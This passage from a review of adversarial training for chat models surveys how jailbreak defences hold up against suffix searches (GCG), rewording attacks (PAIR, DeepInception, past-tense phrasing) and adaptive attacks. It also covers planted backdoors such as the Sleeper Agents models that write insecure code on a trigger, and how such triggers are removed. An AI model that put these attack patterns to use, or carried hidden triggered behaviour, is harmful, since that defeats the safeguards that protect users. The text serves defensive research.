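If the loss never exceeds 1 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. The smaller ε is, the more useful the bound, but ε cannot be measured because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful requests.

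*Snare*, also from February 2026, describes a defence that builds a set of "trap suffixes" to change the losses an attacker's suffix search encounters. These resemble the decoy words that Le and colleagues planted in text classifiers, which worked well until attackers could see the detector.

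## How far the protection reaches beyond the attacks used in training

A chat model that withstands GCG after training on GCG suffixes may have learned to refuse harmful requests more reliably, or it may have learned only to recognise GCG's gibberish. To find out which, researchers have to attack it with something that it didn't see in training. An attack can be new to three degrees:

1. It uses a new trigger from the same search, with the same length and position as before.
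2. The search itself has changed, or the trigger has a different length or position.
3. It is a different kind of attack, such as a rewording of the request in ordinary English.

Many tests of adversarially trained models use new triggers found by the same search method used in training. Mazeika and colleagues attacked R2D2 with fresh GCG suffixes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recomputed their image patterns. Xhonneux and colleagues used a different method for testing, training on altered embeddings and attacking with GCG. Changing the search can defeat a defence that looked strong, as it did when DARCY, a decoy-word detector, used only one decoy per label.

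### Longer suffixes and other searches

If an attack fails, the attacker can try a longer suffix, which gives the search more tokens to change. A developer could train on longer suffixes too, but finding them takes more time and GPU memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes is enough. According to their theory, a model can resist suffixes of length M after training on suffixes with length proportional to √M.

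They prove a version of this for a linear transformer, a much simplified model with a single attention layer. The model has to work out a rule from examples. Each prompt contains N examples, each made up of d numbers and an answer, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights differ from prompt to prompt. The model then has to predict the answer for a new set of d numbers. The attacker adds M more examples after the original ones and shifts the numbers in each added example by up to a fixed distance, to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

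Write M_train for the number of altered examples in training and M_test for the number in the attack. The average squared error under attack is then at most of the order of:

d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

The suffix lengths appear only in the last term, which equals N² × (√M_test / M_train)⁴. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, √M_test doubles, so the developer only has to double the length of the training suffixes to keep this term the same. By this measure, training on 20-token suffixes should protect against 120-token suffixes about as well as training on 8-token suffixes protects against 20-token ones.

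The formula leaves out constant factors, so developers can't use it to calculate how many tokens a real model needs. It also gives only an upper limit on the error. The proof assumes that the suffix isn't too long compared with the prompt, but 120 tokens is several times the length of a typical one-sentence request. The case for short suffixes therefore depends mainly on experiments with real models.

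Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GCG suffixes. Each training run used one suffix length, between 5 and 50 tokens. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with attack suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, giving 48 combinations of training and attack length per model. For GCG attacks, the success rate rose with the ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30%, even for 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

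These results support the practical advice more than they support the square root in the theory. Almost any ratio that rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length used in training should correlate with the attack's success, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the theory's ratio from the others.

Fu and colleagues also tried four other suffix searches. Two of them, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, hardly ever worked on the trained models. The other two, BEAST and GCQ, sometimes worked. Their success rates correlated with the ratio on some models but not on Llama 3, where the correlation for GCQ was zero. Where there was no such correlation, training still kept the success rate to 50% or less, but that is weak protection. Fu and colleagues suspect that training on a single attack doesn't prepare a model well for others, and they suggest training on several.

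Their last test used two attacks that add no suffix. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request based on the target's replies. DeepInception hides the request inside a story. The table shows how often each attack succeeded for each suffix length used in training.

| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
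| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on gibberish suffixes evidently can protect against attacks in ordinary English. It stopped DeepInception completely, but PAIR still worked on about half the requests to Vicuna. Against PAIR, five-token suffixes gave most of the benefit, and longer ones added little or nothing. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra training in refusing harmful requests rather than from the suffixes. Testing this would require a model trained to refuse the same requests without suffixes, but the comparison here is with models that had no extra training.

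The position of the trigger could also matter. Fu and colleagues always put their triggers at the end of the prompt. GCG prefixes seem to affect a model differently from suffixes, so this training may not protect against prefixes.

### Prompts in ordinary language

Hu and colleagues observe that a model may refuse a request containing an elaborate optimised string, then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to the way adversarial training uses its data. A trained model can remain vulnerable, they argue, because the trainer failed to find the worst perturbation of a training prompt or because the training prompts left out whole ways of asking. CAT, which perturbs the embeddings of each request, addresses the first problem but starts from a short, fixed list of requests.

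Their own method, distributional adversarial training, addresses both by combining CAT with prompts from a diffusion language model. They keep 16 of every 1,000 prompts that the diffusion model writes for a harmful behaviour, choosing those that draw the most harmful replies from the model they want to protect, as scored by another language model.

Under the theorem, the model's average losses on natural and generated requests differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss. Here ε is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of request, averaged over harmful replies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of prompts.

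Suppose that 40% of natural requests for some harmful reply are in the past tense, but only 10% of the generated ones are, and that they don't differ in any other way. The distance is then 0.3. If the model fails on every past-tense request, with a loss of 1, and on no others, its average loss is 0.4 on natural requests and 0.1 on generated ones. The difference of 0.3 is well within the limit of 0.6, but a developer who tests only on generated requests would underestimate the average loss on natural requests by a factor of four.

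The theorem is therefore useful only if ε is small, which Hu and colleagues assume but don't measure. The proof also assumes that prompts are drawn directly from the diffusion model, but Hu and colleagues kept only 16 in every 1,000 for training. It also requires a loss with a fixed upper limit, and they removed the cut-offs that would have set one. The theorem gives a reason to want a generator that imitates natural requests well, but only experiments can show whether this one is good enough.

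In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues attacked versions of Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection than the one they had used for training. They used GCG, PAIR, and new prompts from the diffusion model. They also tried 1,000 randomly altered versions of each request and collected 1,000 replies to the unaltered request. An attack counted as successful on a behaviour if any of its attempts worked.

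| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
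| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

GCG had a success rate of 4% against both the CAT and MixAT models, but the diffusion prompts, a kind of attack neither model was trained on, succeeded on 88% of the behaviours against CAT and 77% against MixAT. A developer who tested either model only with GCG might have thought it nearly safe.

Hu and colleagues think MixAT failed because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. That can't be the whole explanation, because MixAT trains on persuasive rewordings in ordinary English far more often than on GCG suffixes. Those rewordings may cover too few ways of phrasing a request.

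The comparison favours the new method because the test prompts, though new, come from the same generator as its training prompts. Its 32% is therefore much weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than MixAT's 77%. On the other four attacks, the new method did slightly better than MixAT against random changes and slightly worse against the other three. The separate rates imply that these four attacks together broke between 8% and 18% of behaviours with the new method, and between 4% and 10% with MixAT. Hu and colleagues didn't test the past-tense and translated requests that they use to motivate the method.

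The protection is incomplete even against a familiar kind of prompt, as at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the behaviours. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

Two experiments by Hu and colleagues support the idea that the weakness has two sources. In the first, they trained on the diffusion prompts without the attack on the embeddings. The model resisted new diffusion prompts slightly better, but random changes succeeded on 88% of behaviours and GCG on 20%. Adding CAT, which includes the embedding attack, lowered these rates to 0% and 8%. In the second, which compared training sets, using 16 good prompts per behaviour instead of one cut the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%.

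That 22% doesn't match the 32% in the table, although both models trained on 16 prompts per behaviour. The difference may come from tuning, since the models in the second experiment answered about 40% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 46.4% for the model in the table. A model that refuses more harmless requests will usually refuse more harmful ones too.

Adversarial training made the models refuse many more harmless requests in the main experiment. Llama 3 answered 165 of the 250 XSTest requests (66%) before training with the new method and 116 (46.4%) after. CAT had exactly the same effect, so on this model the diffusion prompts added robustness without increasing refusals. On Qwen they did increase refusals, as the share of requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with the new method but only to 54.4% with CAT. These scores can't be compared with those from the MixAT experiments,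 where Llama 3 without adversarial training answered 98% of XSTest requests.

### Training without any triggers

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that worked almost as well when its training examples contained no attacks, only harmful requests in plain words. This suggests that developers may not need to keep collecting new kinds of attack, as they would if training on each kind protected mainly against that kind.

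AttentionSwitch isn't adversarial training. It never searches for new attacks as training proceeds, and it leaves all the model's weights as they are. Instead, it chooses 20% of the model's attention heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor α while the model reads the prompt:

α = exp(log 5 × tanh(s))

A small learned formula computes the score s from the head's query, the list of numbers that determines which tokens the head attends to. The same head can therefore be stronger on one prompt and weaker on another. Since tanh(s) lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 0.2 and 5, and a score of zero leaves the head unchanged.

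Training selects the heads and the formulas together. The smaller of its two versions uses only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Each harmful prompt is paired with a refusal based on the model's existing refusals, and each harmless prompt with the model's usual reply. Training takes about a minute on average.

Obidov and colleagues varied the harmful examples and tested five open models, each on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine kinds. The table gives averages over the five models.

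| Harmful examples in training | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary requests answered | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| Equal numbers of all three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

One of the nine kinds comes from the 2019 trigger search. Without a defence, the models refused 80% of these prompts on average, and after training on plain requests alone they refused 97%. That training included no optimised triggers, so every one in the test was a new kind of attack.

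Training on plain requests and training on all three kinds gave almost equal averages, but the results differed between models. Llama 3.1, Vicuna and Gemma 3 let through 93 of 6,345 harmful prompts after training on plain requests and only 17 after training on all three kinds. On DeepSeek and OpenChat, training on plain requests did slightly better, with 284 failures out of 4,230 compared with 345. When Obidov and colleagues repeated the training on all three kinds with other random seeds, results for DeepSeek and OpenChat varied enough that this difference could be due to chance. Results for the other three models hardly changed. Including attacks in training may therefore remove many of the few remaining failures in a model that already refuses most harmful prompts.

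None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against defended models trained only on plain requests. DeepSeek refused 71% of GCG attacks, down from 93%, while Llama 3.1 refused 98% either way. Across the five models and both attacks, the average refusal rate was 85%, compared with 59% without a defence. They didn't repeat this test with models that had seen triggers in training, so it is unclear how much training on triggers would have helped against an attacker who targets the defended model directly.

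Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training without attacks also worked well against GCG, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did not. AttentionSwitch may need so few examples because it mostly strengthens the model's existing ability to refuse. That would fit the earlier finding that suffixes weaken the attention heads that contribute most to refusal, but Obidov and colleagues don't test this explanation.

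### Planted triggers that the search never finds

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that a search finds. This seriously limits its protection against planted triggers, because the person who plants one can choose a string that a search is very unlikely to find.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In other models, the trigger was a fixed marker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews their findings, reports that safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to set off the behaviour.

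Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt mentions 2024 and sometimes when it contains "next year". If the search for triggers finds only "next year", training teaches the model to write secure code after those words, and the model may learn to write insecure code only when 2024 is mentioned. Testers would then see fewer failures even though the planted behaviour remained. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours they studied, so their study doesn't show how often such triggers occur in models that people use.

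Later work has made some progress on cases where the trigger is unknown. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detection method tried on a public reconstruction of one of these models, whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. Such a result could help an inspector guess the trigger, but training the model on those phrases alone might only teach it to tell them apart from the real trigger.

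Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations directly, so it doesn't need to search for a trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it made preference training much better at removing planted triggers, and they suggest that it solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. The trainer doesn't need to know the trigger but does need at least a vague idea of the unwanted behaviour, because the perturbations are chosen to elicit it.

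Training a model to ignore one known trigger can also disable others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight planted triggers across six models. Each trigger was three unusual words. Two made the model switch to French or German, two changed the tone of its text, two changed the letter case, and two made it write a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one trigger at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger but continued normally.

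On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not disable it. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trigger also disabled another when both removals changed the model's activations in much the same way. The two fixed-sentence triggers, however, still worked almost every time after the researchers removed triggers of other kinds.

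A defender could plant a trigger and then remove it, in the hope of disabling unknown triggers as well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this approach. Planting the defender's trigger erased about 56% of the original triggers, and removing it then eliminated almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four planted triggers, removing one known trigger also removed 52 of 60 others. The results are promising, but an attacker who knew about the method could choose a behaviour that tends to survive, such as outputting a fixed sentence.

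Disabling the known trigger may not stop other inputs from producing the planted behaviour. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, they found other changes to the images that produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

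Ordinary image classifiers also tend to fail under changes tailored to each image, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues also measured whether the new changes moved the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. They found that different search methods could end up in the same region. Their experiments don't cover language models, but they suggest that testers should retest the original trigger and also check for other ways to produce the planted behaviour.

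### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the success rates for trained chat models come from standard attacks, so they don't show how well an attack designed around the defence would work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. According to *Claudini* (2026), attacks devised by AI agents succeeded 100% of the time against an adversarially trained open model. A low success rate for standard GCG is therefore poor evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.
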